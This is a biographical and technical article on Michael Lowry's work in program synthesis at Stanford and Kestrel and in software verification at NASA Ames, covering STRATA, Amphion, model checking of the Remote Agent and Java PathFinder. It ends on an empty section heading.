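# Michael R. Lowry: from automated programming at Stanford to software reliability at NASA Ames

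## Who is Michael Lowry, and what posts has he held?

Michael Randolph Lowry is a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Since the 1980s he has worked on two connected problems, deriving programs automatically from statements of what they must do and checking whether existing programs do what they should. He began at Stanford University and at the Kestrel Institute, a research organization in Palo Alto, and moved to Ames in about 1991. NASA's undated staff biography, *Dr. Michael Lowry*, gives his title as Senior Scientist for Software Reliability.

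His career is hard to follow without a handful of technical terms, so they come first.

### The terms of the field

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must achieve, but not how. In *Algorithm Theories and Design Tactics*, Smith and Lowry (1990) defined a specification by four parts: a set D of inputs, a set R of outputs, a condition I(x) that an input x must meet, and a condition O(x, z) that holds when z is an acceptable answer for x. For sorting, D and R are both the set of all lists of numbers, I(x) holds for any list, and O(x, z) requires that z contain the same numbers as x, with none smaller than the number before it. Programmers know dozens of ways to sort a list, and the specification doesn't determine which one a program uses.

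Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification. A lecture from the University of Washington illustrates it with the small example of multiplying a number by four and adding one. In binary, multiplying by four is the same as shifting the digits two places to the left, so one rule replaces the multiplication with a shift. Another rule replaces the shift and the addition with a single processor instruction that does both. Every rule preserves meaning, so if the starting expression was right, the result is too. This is deductive synthesis, the kind Lowry has worked on. It requires the user to supply a complete specification and enough axioms (statements that the system takes as true) to describe the subject. The rival approach, inductive synthesis, can start from a partial specification, such as a few examples of inputs and outputs, and needs no axioms, but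 its guarantees are weaker. In *Knowledge and Reasoning In Program Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1975) argued that a synthesis system needs extensive knowledge of the field its programs serve, as well as the ability to reason and write code. Waldinger later became one of Lowry's collaborators.

The reasoning is usually done by a theorem prover, which is software that searches for a logical proof of a statement from given axioms. Suppose the prover has the axiom that x + 1 is greater than x for every whole number x, and a user asks it to prove that for every x there is some larger number z. A constructive proof has to produce such a z, and x + 1 will do. This gives the program "return x + 1," which meets the specification "find a number larger than the input." Deductive synthesis does the same thing with much longer proofs. In a 1998 talk abstract, *Automated Software Engineering Research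 at NASA Ames*, Lowry, Van Baalen and Havelund named SNARK, from the research institute SRI, as the prover for their work at Ames. SNARK works by refutation, which means it assumes the statement is false and looks for a contradiction.

Verification means checking that an existing program meets its stated requirements. Testing is the familiar way to do this, but it finds a fault only if the tester happens to try an input that triggers it. For example, a routine that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum will pass every test with small numbers, then fail when the sum is larger than the computer can store. For this reason, the NASA group described on the *Robust Software Engineering* page also uses what it calls analytic verification, in which algorithms examine specifications, code and models mathematically. The group presents this as a complement to testing, not a replacement.

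Model checking is one analytic method. It automatically explores the states a system can reach, looking for a violation of a stated property. For example, two tasks on a spacecraft might both need the antenna and the data recorder. One task reserves the antenna first and the recorder second, while the other reserves them in the opposite order. Usually one task finishes before the other starts and nothing goes wrong. But if each makes its first reservation before either makes its second, both wait forever. A model checker finds this bad order by trying all the possible ones, whereas testing might hit it once in thousands of runs. The number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the program, so engineers often have to check a simplified model of it. Lowry and colleagues reported that model checking found real faults of this general kind, "subtle concurrency errors", in the Remote Agent,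 a program for controlling spacecraft autonomously, and that normal testing would have missed them.

Static analysis examines program code for defects without running it. If a program sets aside ten memory slots, numbered 0 to 9, and a loop writes to slots 0 to 10, an analyzer can work out from the code that the counter reaches 10 and report the write past the last slot. It estimates the range of values a variable might take, and if that estimate is too wide, it will also report faults that can never occur.

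Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that software is fit for a safety-critical use. An airline in the United States cannot carry passengers on a plane with a new type of autopilot until the Federal Aviation Administration has accepted the maker's evidence about it. That evidence can include verification results, but the regulator makes the decision, and even a flawless program cannot be used on passenger flights without the required evidence.

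### Stanford and Kestrel, 1982 to about 1990

Before he worked on program synthesis, Lowry studied scene analysis, the interpretation of images by computer. The first entry in dblp's bibliography *Michael R. Lowry* is a 1982 paper on physical constraints in scene analysis. The next is a 1983 paper with Patrick Winston, Boris Katz and Thomas Binford on learning physical descriptions of objects from definitions of their function. Binford, a Stanford professor known for work on computer vision, became Lowry's doctoral adviser.

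By 1987 Lowry's subject had changed to the design of algorithms by programs. The theme of *Algorithm Synthesis through Problem Reformulation*, a conference paper of that year, was that a program can design an algorithm by restating a problem until it fits a general method. The dissertation had the same theme. In the paper Lowry gave two affiliations, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Kestrel Institute, which were parallel posts. A contract from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the Stanford work, and one from the Office of Naval Research paid for the work at Kestrel. Lowry thanked Binford, along with Douglas Smith and Cordell Green of Kestrel.

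The better date for Lowry's doctorate is 1989, though most of the ideas were in place by 1987. His 1987 paper cites the dissertation, which has the same title, as a Stanford thesis of that year. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Michael Randolph Lowry* entry dates the degree to 1989 and lists Binford as the adviser, and the dblp entry for the thesis also has 1989. The 1987 citation was most likely to a draft, because Lowry wrote at the time that the methods were still "being implemented" in a program called STRATA. The degree was certainly complete by late 1989, when a University of Toronto seminar notice, *Dr. Michael R. Lowry, Thursday 23 November 1989* (Haloulos, 1989), used the title "Dr." and referred readers to the thesis for the mathematical details.

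The Toronto notice and the 1990 paper with Smith both list Kestrel as Lowry's only affiliation. He was a principal investigator there, the person responsible for a research grant. He also edited the 662-page collection *Automating software design* with Robert McCartney (Lowry and McCartney, 1991).

### The move to Ames

NASA's biography of Lowry does not give the year of arrival at Ames, but other documents point to 1991. NASA's 1990 progress report on the Ames artificial intelligence branch describes 45 technical staff and a long list of projects, none of them on software engineering. *Artificial Intelligence Research Branch 1992 Progress Report and Future Plans*, the March 1992 report by the heads of the branch (Friedland and Zweben, 1992), describes a new project on "knowledge-based software engineering" that Lowry "was hired recently to lead." According to the report, Lowry had spent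 the past year working with Smadar Kedar, a researcher in the branch, and it lists a joint paper by the two from a 1991 workshop. Late 1990 is also possible, since the Kestrel address on the 1990 paper shows only where Lowry was when the paper was prepared.

The first task was to help translate Fortran programs into C. In 1990 NASA's Johnson Space Center had put forty programmers to work on this as part of moving the programs from IBM mainframes to Unix workstations. Commercial translators existed, but according to Friedland and Zweben people seldom used them, because the resulting code was unreadable and therefore hard to maintain. Lowry and Kedar designed a "Learning Translator". A programmer would show it how a few fragments should look in the new language, and it would generalize the examples into translation rules and work out the conditions under which each rule was correct. By March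 1992 they had only simulated it, on operations on data structures, and the branch had yet to decide whether a prototype was worth building. The plan for 1993 put more emphasis on an assistant that would find library routines which together provably met a user's specification, and the group later built something close to this.

Although Lowry worked at Ames in these years, his employer seems to have been a contractor, Recom Technologies. The title page of *Proceedings of the Workshop on Change of Representation and Problem Reformulation* (Lowry 1992), dated April 1992, has Recom's name above the Ames address. *Workshop Notes AAAI-92 Workshop on Automating Software Design* (Keller 1992) gave the same affiliation for Lowry that July, and NASA's catalog entry for *AMPHION* (Lowry, Philpot and colleagues 1994) listed Lowry and three Ames colleagues under Recom in October 1994. But *Symmetry as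 Bias* (Lowry 1992) gave only his Ames branch, so an Ames address in this period is weak evidence of who employed a researcher. Richard Keller, who edited the July workshop notes, worked in the same branch and was listed in the notes under another contractor, Sterling Software.

It is unclear when Lowry moved from Recom to NASA's own staff. He probably moved between the 1994 paper and the 1998 talk, which lists his affiliation only as the Computational Sciences Division at Ames. *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, an invited conference paper from 2002, lists the same division. Neither listing proves that he was a civil servant, for the reason just given.

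An undated SpaceNews announcement, from when Henry McDonald was director of Ames, described Lowry as chief of research in advanced software engineering technology. It covered a five-year, $23.3 million agreement for Carnegie Mellon University to study how to make NASA's software more dependable. Lowry, who was trained in proofs, called the agreement a chance to develop "an empirically based science for software dependability." A NASA division brochure from about 2005 gives him as the contact for the Robust Software Engineering group, which develops verification and synthesis tools. NASA lists Joseph Coughlan as the group's lead from 2009 to 2015. Lowry appears on the same page as Chief Scientist, among the group's affiliates rather than its regular members.

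### Posts since 2008

According to NASA, Lowry was software architect from 2008 to 2011 for Lunar Surface Systems, the part of the agency's Moon program concerned with equipment such as habitats and rovers. A software architect decides, before the code is written, how to divide a large system into parts and how those parts exchange information. This differed from his earlier posts, since a verification researcher mostly works on code that others have finished. In 2010 he was also software lead in NASA's study of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars.

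Lowry then served from 2012 to 2015 as DARPA's chief scientist for META, a project on the design of cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as vehicles in which software and moving parts depend on each other. Its aim was to make these systems "correct by design," which means that the design method itself is meant to guarantee the required properties, rather than leaving engineers to find faults by repeatedly building and testing prototypes. Say a motor can deliver 200 newton-meters of torque and a gearbox can withstand only 180. If models of both parts record these limits, a design tool can reject the pairing before anything is built. This approach extends program synthesis to physical machinery and has the same weakness, because the guarantee covers only what the models describe. If the model of another gearbox records a limit of 250 when the part really fails at 150, the tool will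 accept the pairing and the gearbox will break.

NASA also names Lowry as the Ames lead on a high-performance space computer, without giving dates. Radiation in space can corrupt a chip's data or damage the chip itself, and spacecraft have little electricity to spare. The project aims to build a processor that tolerates radiation, draws very little power and still reaches tens of gigaflops, or tens of billions of arithmetic operations a second. Lowry is also interested in neuromorphic computing, which uses circuits modeled loosely on nerve cells. The hope is that it could improve aerospace processors by further factors of ten, allowing them to run "smart agents" aboard spacecraft and aircraft. This work relates fairly directly to the rest of his career, because software that plans and diagnoses for itself needs far more computation than a traditional flight program. Since 2015 Lowry has led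 one effort to develop such software, the Autonomy Operating System, a project to build an automated pilot.

Neither Lowry's NASA biography nor his publication record shows whether he still holds the senior scientist post at the end of 2026. The biography lists the post under the Exploration Technology Directorate at Ames and describes the Autonomy Operating System as continuing work, but the latest year it mentions is 2015. The dblp list of his publications, last updated in January 2025, ends with a 2017 paper on the timing of software components.

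## What did he work out at Stanford and Kestrel?

In a 1987 conference paper, Lowry explained how problem reformulation works and used it to derive the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make when labor and materials are limited.

### Why restate the problem?

By 1987 AI researchers had built expert systems that could diagnose faults and configure equipment, tasks that mostly involve choosing among known alternatives. They had been less successful with systems that design things, including programs, and Lowry saw a flaw in each of the usual approaches. Deriving a design from first principles takes too much search. If a theorem prover can apply any of twenty rules at each step, there are about ten trillion possible ten-step derivations, and a useful program may need a much longer one. Using a library of design templates,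 which are program outlines with blanks to fill in, shortens the search, but the templates are too rigid for new problems. For example, a template for finding the lowest square on a map by always moving to a lower adjacent square is useless for planning a delivery route, although the same strategy of making small improvements would work there.

Lowry's answer was to store the strategy without the squares and have the program restate each new problem in the strategy's terms. Restating a problem can make it much easier. Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is awkward in this form, but arranging the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, turns it into tic-tac-toe. The players can then use any method for playing tic-tac-toe.

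Saul Amarel had shown the potential of reformulation about twenty years earlier, and from about 1980 several researchers looked for ways to restate problems to suit one kind of algorithm. One of them, Douglas Smith of Kestrel, worked on divide and conquer, which splits a problem into smaller ones and combines their solutions. Lowry wanted a single representation that would work for all such methods.

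He used parameterized theories for this. A parameterized theory is a set of symbols with axioms that constrain them. Some of the symbols are open, and a program applies the theory by replacing them with terms from a particular problem. The replacement is valid if the axioms remain true. For example, a theory of ranking might have an open symbol for "at least as good as" and an axiom that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. "Costs no more than" can replace this symbol. "Beats or ties with" in rock-paper-scissors can't, because rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock loses to paper.

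Computer scientists had developed these theories to describe types of data independently of how a machine stores them, and Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall had extended them to specification languages. Lowry applied them to knowledge about design. One attraction was that theories combine more easily than templates. In his dissertation, he combined local search with the theory behind GPS, an early AI problem solver, and got selection sort, a simple sorting algorithm.

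### The four layers of local search

Local search starts with one candidate answer and repeatedly moves to a better one nearby. Lowry described it in four layers, each adding axioms, and usually new open symbols, to the one before.

The first layer covers input and output, and defines an optimization problem. Its symbols stand for a domain D of candidates, a cost relation for comparing them, the states a program passes through between Begin and End, and a function Value that gives the candidate held in each state. The cost relation must rank any two candidates consistently. A state counts as End exactly when no candidate in D has a lower cost than the one it holds. This layer doesn't specify how to find that candidate.

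The second layer gives the applicability conditions, the features a problem must have for local search to work. It adds a relation called Neighbor, with two axioms. The first requires that a chain of neighbors connect any candidate to any other. The second requires that a candidate at least as good as all its neighbors also be the best overall. Without the second axiom, the search could get stuck at a candidate that none of its neighbors improve on, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

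The third layer is the algorithm structure. It adds a function Next, which maps each state to the following one, and requires every move to lead to a neighbor whose cost is no higher. It doesn't specify which neighbor to pick when several have a lower cost. The last layer concerns performance. If the search never revisits a candidate, it takes no more steps than there are candidates. Lowry called this a weak bound. Even a method that tried every candidate would satisfy it.

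### How STRATA designs an algorithm

STRATA, the system in which Lowry was implementing all this, follows a four-step method:

1. Choose a parameterized theory, or the next layer of one already chosen.
2. Propagate constraints, which means working out what the choices so far imply for the symbols that are still open.
3. Generate terms from the problem that satisfy those constraints, and fill the open symbols with them.
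4. Repeat until the constraints fully determine Next, at which point the algorithm is complete.

Step 1 is usually easy because there are only a few theories to choose from. Step 3 is the bottleneck, since the right term may be a complicated expression that doesn't appear in the problem statement. STRATA therefore also has heuristics for filling particular symbols. Lowry wrote these as parameterized theories too, so the system can apply them the same way it applies the design methods.

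### Deriving the simplex algorithm

The simplex algorithm solves linear optimization problems, in which both the cost and the limits are simple weighted sums. Here is a small one:

Minimize −3x − 2y, where x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and neither x nor y is negative.

If x and y are tons of two products that earn profits of 3 and 2 per ton, minimizing −3x − 2y is the same as maximizing profit. The standard form uses equations, so we add two "slack" variables, s and t, for the unused part of each limit. This gives x + y + s = 4 and x + t = 3, with no variable negative. The constraint matrix has m = 2 rows, one per equation, and n = 4 columns, one per variable.

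STRATA first fills in the symbols of the input and output layer. D becomes the set of all points that satisfy the limits, and the cost relation becomes a comparison of two weighted sums. The starting value stays open, except that it must be a point in D. The simplex algorithm's first phase finds such a point. In the example this takes no work, because (0, 0) satisfies every limit.

D still contains infinitely many points, so the next move is to shrink it. One of the heuristics looks for a property that at least one optimal answer is sure to have, and discards every candidate without it. A textbook theorem supplies the property. The points that satisfy the limits form a polygon (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and if there is a best point at all, one of the vertices is a best point. To find a vertex, choose m of the columns, set the other variables to zero and solve the equations. The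 example has six pairs of columns, and four of them give a vertex:

| Columns | Solution | Point (x, y) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, t | s = 4, t = 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x, s | x = 3, s = 1 | (3, 0) | −9 |
| x, y | x = 3, y = 1 | (3, 1) | −11 |
| y, t | y = 4, t = 3 | (0, 4) | −8 |
| x, t | x = 4, t = −1 | outside the limits | |
| y, s | no solution | | |

STRATA then uses another heuristic to choose which vertices count as neighbors. This heuristic keeps neighborhoods small, because each step would examine the whole list if every vertex were a neighbor of every other. It defines neighbors as candidates within some distance K of each other, and looks for the smallest K at which a local optimum is still a global one.

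This requires a measure of distance between vertices, which STRATA builds from two functions. The inner function compares two sets of columns and returns a third set, and the outer function turns that set into a number. The system first tries "number of elements" as the outer function. The axioms of distance then constrain the inner function. It must return the empty set when the two vertices are the same and a non-empty set when they differ, and the order of the vertices must not matter. The symmetric difference, which is the set of elements in exactly one of the two sets, meets these conditions. STRATA then checks the remaining axiom, that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

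Two different sets of the same size differ by at least two elements, one removed and one added, so the smallest useful K is 2. A K of 2 is also large enough, because the polygon has no dents where a search could get stuck. So neighbors are vertices whose column sets differ by one swap. This saves a lot of work on larger problems. With 50 rows and 100 columns, there are about 10<sup>29</sup> possible column sets, but each has at most 2,500 neighbors.

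Putting this definition into the third layer gives the constraints on Next. The program must stop at a vertex if no neighbor has a lower cost, and otherwise move to a neighbor whose cost is no higher. In the example it starts at (0, 0), where the cost is 0, and the constraints allow it to move to either (3, 0) or (0, 4). Moving to (3, 0), which has the lower cost of the two, replaces column t with x and brings the cost to −9. Replacing s with y then leads to (3, 1), where the cost is −11. Its neighbors have costs of −9 and −8, so the search stops.

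The 1987 paper describes a vertex as a point with m nonzero coordinates, which is true in the example and usually true elsewhere, but not always. If the limit on x were 4 instead of 3, the best point would be (4, 0), where x is the only nonzero variable and three different column pairs describe the same point. Lowry knew that a vertex could have several descriptions, and his design decisions included a fixed ordering of the column sets to stop a search from circling among candidates of equal cost. He referred readers to the dissertation for the full derivation.

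### How much did STRATA do?

STRATA needed a lot of knowledge as input: the definition of the problem, theorems from linear algebra and a library of design methods. The central insight of the simplex algorithm, that the search can be confined to vertices, came from one of these theorems. STRATA had to work out the fit between the problem and the method, including the measure of distance. Its output was the set of constraints on Next. To turn these into a program, Lowry planned to transform them into rules, which the compiler for a language called Refine would translate into Lisp code. Cordell Green, who founded Kestrel in 1981, helped develop Refine. According to Kestrel Institute's *Dr. Cordell Green*, one of his papers on program synthesis provided the basis for the language.

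The simplex algorithm was also forty years old by then, and it is easier to stock a library with the right theorems and heuristics when you know the answer, so the derivation is weaker evidence than the design of a new algorithm would be. Lowry did have some evidence that the library was not tailored to the simplex algorithm, because a similar derivation of the distance works for the minimal spanning tree problem, which asks for the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, and for approximate solutions to the traveling salesman problem. He suggested that a program could learn from such cases to measure distance by the size of the symmetric difference whenever the candidates are subsets of a larger set.

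It is also unclear how much of the derivation ran on a computer in 1987, when STRATA was unfinished. STRATA was a prototype by November 1989, according to the seminar notice that Haloulos posted in Toronto. The clearest statement came a year later, when Smith and Lowry reported that an implemented design procedure for local search had derived "a variant of the classic simplex algorithm." They gave the result only this one sentence and didn't say how much help the procedure needed. I would therefore treat the derivation as showing that the method can work, but not how well it works on unfamiliar problems.

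Their 1990 paper has more on that question, although most of the evidence comes from Smith's system, KIDS. The paper concentrates on global search, which starts with the set of all candidates and repeatedly splits it, discarding parts that cannot contain a solution. A KIDS user defines the terms of a problem, supplies laws about them and then picks design steps from menus. By early 1989 the system had produced more than two dozen global search algorithms. One of them lists cyclic difference sets. These are sets of whole numbers that, when shifted with wraparound at a fixed limit, always have the same number of elements in common with the original set, however far the numbers are shifted. Smith and Lowry reported that the program had found a set missing from the standard tables, {0, 1, 4, 6} with wraparound at 13. This is less of a discovery than it sounds, because doubling each number in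 the well-known set {0, 1, 3, 9}, subtracting the results from 6 and wrapping around at 13 gives the same set.

### The other publications, 1982 to 1992

Lowry's first computer vision paper, *Modeling and Using Physical Constraints in Scene Analysis*, came from SRI rather than Stanford. In it, Fischler, Barnard and colleagues (1982) argued that an image alone cannot determine the scene it shows, so a vision system needs explicit models of things like the camera and the lighting. In 1987 Lowry suggested that STRATA might learn new heuristics with the method Winston, Katz and colleagues presented in *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents* (1983).

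Two of Lowry's papers are about simplifying a problem before designing an algorithm for it. *The Abstraction/Implementation Model of Problem Reformulation* (1987), the companion to the simplex paper, covers reformulation through abstraction. *Invariant Logic* (1988) presents a calculus for reasoning about a problem's symmetries. Lowry had partially implemented this calculus in STRATA. Suppose a workshop has two identical machines. Swapping their labels turns any schedule into an equivalent one, so a program can treat the pair as a single schedule, or add a rule that the first job always goes on machine A. Either way, it has about half as many schedules to search.

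Green joined the editors, Lowry and McCartney, in writing the overview chapter of the 1991 collection *Automating Software Design*.

*Symmetry as Bias*, the 1992 paper Lowry wrote at Ames, extended his interest in symmetry to physics. It describes a program called Erlanger that reconstructs part of how Einstein arrived at special relativity. The program first checks the older equations relating the measurements of two observers in relative motion, and finds that they conflict with a constant speed of light. It then takes a more general form of the equations, with three unknown coefficients, and requires light to travel at the same speed in both directions for both observers. This leaves one unknown, which the program finds by requiring that converting a measurement to the other observer's frame and back changes nothing. The result is the Lorentz transformations, the central equations of special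 relativity. As with the simplex algorithm, the answer was already known and Lowry supplied the general form. The procedures for reducing the problem to three unknowns were still under development, as were the extensions for deriving relativistic dynamics.

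## What did he and his colleagues build at NASA Ames?

Lowry's group at Ames built tools that generate software from specifications and tools that look for faults in software people have written. In his invited 2002 paper, Lowry explained why he thought NASA needed both, starting from the difference between a broken part and an incorrect program.

### Why a spare computer doesn't help

Hardware usually fails because a part breaks or wears out. Two copies of a part rarely break at the same moment, so engineers can protect a spacecraft by adding a spare. Software fails when events trigger a mistake that was already in the design, which Lowry calls a latent design error. A second computer running the same program has the same mistake.

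The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 shows the problem. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. About 40 seconds after launch, this software tried to store a number related to horizontal velocity in a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The number didn't fit because Ariane 5 had a much greater horizontal velocity than Ariane 4. The engineers had left out the usual protection against such overflows to save computing time. The backup computer was running the same code and failed too. The control system then treated the error as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit, and the rocket destroyed itself.

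Lowry concluded that past success is a poor guide to the safety of reused software. A bolt that has held under light and heavy loads will probably hold under a medium one. But a program that divides by x − 10 works when x is 5 or 15 and fails when x is 10.

To estimate how the danger grows with size, Lowry developed a model with Cordell Green of Kestrel. It treats a program as a set of 100-line modules. If every module interacted with every other, the number of interactions would grow with the square of the number of modules. Real programs have fewer, and data on the cost and schedule of software projects suggested a power of 1.2. For a program of S lines, the model is

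expected critical errors = c × (S/100)<sup>1.2</sup>

Lowry set the constant c, which comes to about 0.0001, so that a program of 100,000 lines would have 0.4 critical errors on average.

| Lines of code | Expected critical errors | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 200,000 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 0.2% |

The last column isn't in Lowry's paper and assumes that errors occur independently. For comparison, the paper gives 8,000 lines for the flight software of the Galileo probe, 160,000 for Mars Pathfinder and 1.7 million for the International Space Station.

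Lowry wrote that the model "has not been validated". The power of 1.2 describes how cost and schedule grow, and he assumed that errors grow in the same way. The value of 0.4 came from recent missions that included Mars Polar Lander, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Pathfinder, all three of which had serious software trouble. Lowry called it a conservative estimate, but a sample that includes these missions could easily make it too high.

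Lowry also made an important error in his account of Mars Climate Orbiter, writing that a program on the spacecraft calculated thrust in English units and a program on the ground read the result as metric. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the onboard software correctly used metric units. The mistake was in a ground program, which reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds when its specification required newton-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. They were aiming for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometers above Mars, but it probably came within 57 kilometers, well below the minimum survivable altitude of 80 kilometers. The spacecraft had been sending the correct figures to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch.

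This was still a design error that no spare part would have fixed, so the general argument still holds. The investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end. The correction affects the model more than the general argument, because the program sizes in Lowry's paper are for flight software and the faulty code was on the ground.

If the model is roughly right, code generators and analysis tools can both greatly reduce the number of errors. If a generator expands 10,000 lines of specification into 100,000 lines of code and adds no errors of its own, the expected number of errors falls from 0.4 to 0.025. An analysis tool that finds 99% of the errors in a million-line program would cut the expected number from 6.3 to 0.06.

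### Amphion

Amphion was the group's program generator for scientists. Lowry, Andrew Philpot, Thomas Pressburger and Ian Underwood developed it at Ames with Richard Waldinger and Mark Stickel of SRI. Amphion used SNARK, a theorem prover that Stickel had written. *The deductive composition of astronomical software from subroutine libraries* (Stickel, Waldinger and colleagues, 1994) presented the system to specialists in automated deduction.

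It was first used with SPICELIB, a library of Fortran routines for solar system geometry from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The library was very well made, but scientists often didn't have time to learn it. Lowry and colleagues observed that learning a library can look like more work than writing the code from scratch.

For example, a scientist might want to know the angle at which sunlight strikes Jupiter at the point directly below the Galileo spacecraft. The scientist first draws a diagram, using menus to add objects such as Jupiter, the Sun and the spacecraft, and moving the lines between them directly to define how they are related. The scientist then marks the time as the input and the angle as the output and chooses a format for each, without adding any subroutines to the diagram.

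Amphion checks the diagram and translates it into a logical specification, in effect the claim that for every time there is an angle with the required properties. SNARK then looks for a constructive proof of this claim using a domain theory, a set of axioms that describes solar system geometry and the routines in the library. Buntine, Fischer and colleagues (1999) explained in *Transformation Systems at NASA Ames* that some of these axioms solve geometric problems in the abstract. They said others link an abstract operation to a routine that carries it out, or convert a value between formats, for example from the spacecraft's clock to the time system the library uses.

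Finally, Amphion turns the expression from the proof into a Fortran program. The Jupiter program makes twenty calls to library routines. To account for the time light takes to travel, it calculates where Jupiter was when the light reaching Galileo left the planet, and where the Sun was when that same light left the Sun. It then finds the point on Jupiter nearest the spacecraft and calculates the angle between the Sun's direction and a line perpendicular to the surface at that point.

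Amphion produced this program in 52 seconds of processor time on a Sparc 2 workstation. Of the more than one hundred programs it had generated by then, only four took more than three minutes. Lowry and colleagues called this speed unprecedented for deductive synthesis, which Green and Waldinger had both worked on in 1969.

The programs were fairly simple, though, with no branches or loops. According to Buntine and colleagues, a specification of about 30 lines typically became about 100 lines of Fortran, a much smaller expansion than the ten to one in the example above. Lowry and colleagues estimated that Amphion made programmers about ten times as productive, but they based this on qualitative assessments.

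Amphion guarantees only that a program is correct relative to the domain theory. If an axiom states that a routine returns degrees when it really returns radians, SNARK can still find a proof, and the program will be wrong. Lowry and colleagues saw an advantage in relying on the theory, because people could check it once instead of checking every program, though they have to check it again whenever someone changes it. A SPICELIB expert and specialists in program synthesis took three months to write the first version of the theory. The group later wrote a tool that checked the axioms for type errors. They also experimented with a more ambitious procedure, but "got lost" in the equations it produced.

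Changing the theory could also make SNARK much slower, and fixing that took an expert in theorem proving. Lowry and Jeffrey Van Baalen of the University of Wyoming worked on this problem in Meta-Amphion, which looks for groups of axioms that a specialized procedure can replace, so that a single calculation replaces several search steps. They wanted the people who maintain a library to be able to extend its domain theory themselves. In 1999 the group was still building the interface the maintainers would need.

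Amphion/NAV applied the method to aircraft and spacecraft navigation. Whittle, Van Baalen, Lowry, Pressburger, John Penix and colleagues described the system in *Amphion/NAV*. Its programs use Kalman filters, which combine a prediction with noisy measurements and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. If a prediction puts an aircraft at 1,000 meters and an equally reliable sensor puts it at 1,020, the filter estimates 1,010.

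Navigation software needs certification, so Amphion/NAV also produces an English explanation of its code for reviewers. The explanation traces each statement back through the proof to the specification and the axioms. By 2002 the group was working on annotations that would let a separate program check the code for mistakes such as mixed units.

### Checking the Remote Agent

A code generator doesn't help with programs already written by hand, such as the Remote Agent, which planned and carried out the Deep Space 1 spacecraft's activities and diagnosed faults. Its Executive, the part that carried out the plans, ran many tasks at once. In April and May 1997, Klaus Havelund, Lowry and Penix checked some of the Executive's code with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. They described the work in a journal article, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and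 Penix, 2001).

The Executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN can't read, so they translated about 3,000 lines of the code by hand into a 500-line model. The translation took about twelve person-weeks, and the checking took about one more week. A typical run lasted less than 20 seconds.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues found five errors. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes four of them as concurrency errors and the fifth as a minor inefficiency that made some code run twice. The paper's abstract counts all five as concurrency errors, but the detailed account is probably more accurate.

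One of the errors was in a task that watched for problems on the spacecraft. The task checked everything, looked for new events that had arrived in the meantime, and went to sleep if there were none. An event that arrived after the task looked but before it went to sleep would not wake it, so it could miss a problem. The researchers suggested combining looking for events and going to sleep into a single step that no other task could interrupt.

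The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on May 17, 1999. The next morning, after the experiment had met 70% of its objectives, the Executive got stuck because two tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same kind of gap between checking for an event and going to sleep to wait for it, in code that programmers had written after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system tests had failed to trigger the fault. The mission team found it that day, and on Friday, May 21, ran a new six-hour scenario that met the remaining objectives. The team also wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

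That same Friday the Ames group received the Executive's code and a challenge to find the fault for themselves. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who had no hints about the suspected fault, wrote a model of these lines, and by Sunday morning a model checker had found the deadlock. This shows that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly. It's weaker evidence that model checking would have found the fault unaided, because people on both teams had recognized the pattern from 1997.

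Havelund and colleagues explained that the group hadn't checked the rest of the Executive before the flight because the 1997 study was a test of the method. They had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole program. The faulty code also didn't exist at the time of the study.

### Java PathFinder

Translating the code by hand had taken far longer than checking it, so the group developed Java PathFinder to automate the translation. They chose Java partly because Lisp had an uncertain future at NASA. The first version translated Java programs into SPIN's language. The group used it during the weekend challenge, after rewriting the suspicious Lisp code in Java.

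The second version runs compiled Java programs directly and explores their possible states. It stores each state to avoid repeating work, so memory limits the size of the programs it can handle. Compressing the states cut the memory needed by a factor of about ten. Treating two states as the same when they differ only in where objects are stored in memory often reduced the number of states by a similar factor.

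Abstraction also helps, by reducing the number of states a model checker has to explore. In the Remote Agent, each event had a counter that could grow forever, which created endless states. But the faulty task only checked whether the counter had changed, so a tool can replace the number with a yes or no. The simplified program may behave in ways the real one can't, however, which leads to false alarms.

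Lowry reported that one person could analyze 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. One person would need about 260 years to analyze the space station's 1.7 million lines at the 1997 rate, and about eight years at the 2002 rate. This is only an illustration, since the tools couldn't handle a program of that size in one piece. Lowry didn't explain how he measured the rates, and the programs may have differed in difficulty.

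Some outside evidence suggested that the method was useful. Honeywell asked the group to look for a known error in DEOS, an operating system for aircraft, without telling them what it was. The group found it in the way DEOS managed the time allotted to each task, and Honeywell then set up its own model-checking team. In about 2005, NASA released a third version of Java PathFinder as open-source software and counted more than 3,400 downloads in the first five days.

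Lowry seems to have contributed to Java PathFinder mainly as a research leader. For the second version, he cited a paper by Willem Visser, Havelund, Guillaume Brat and SeungJoon Park. NASA listed Penix as the contact for the third version.

### The group Lowry led, and what became of it

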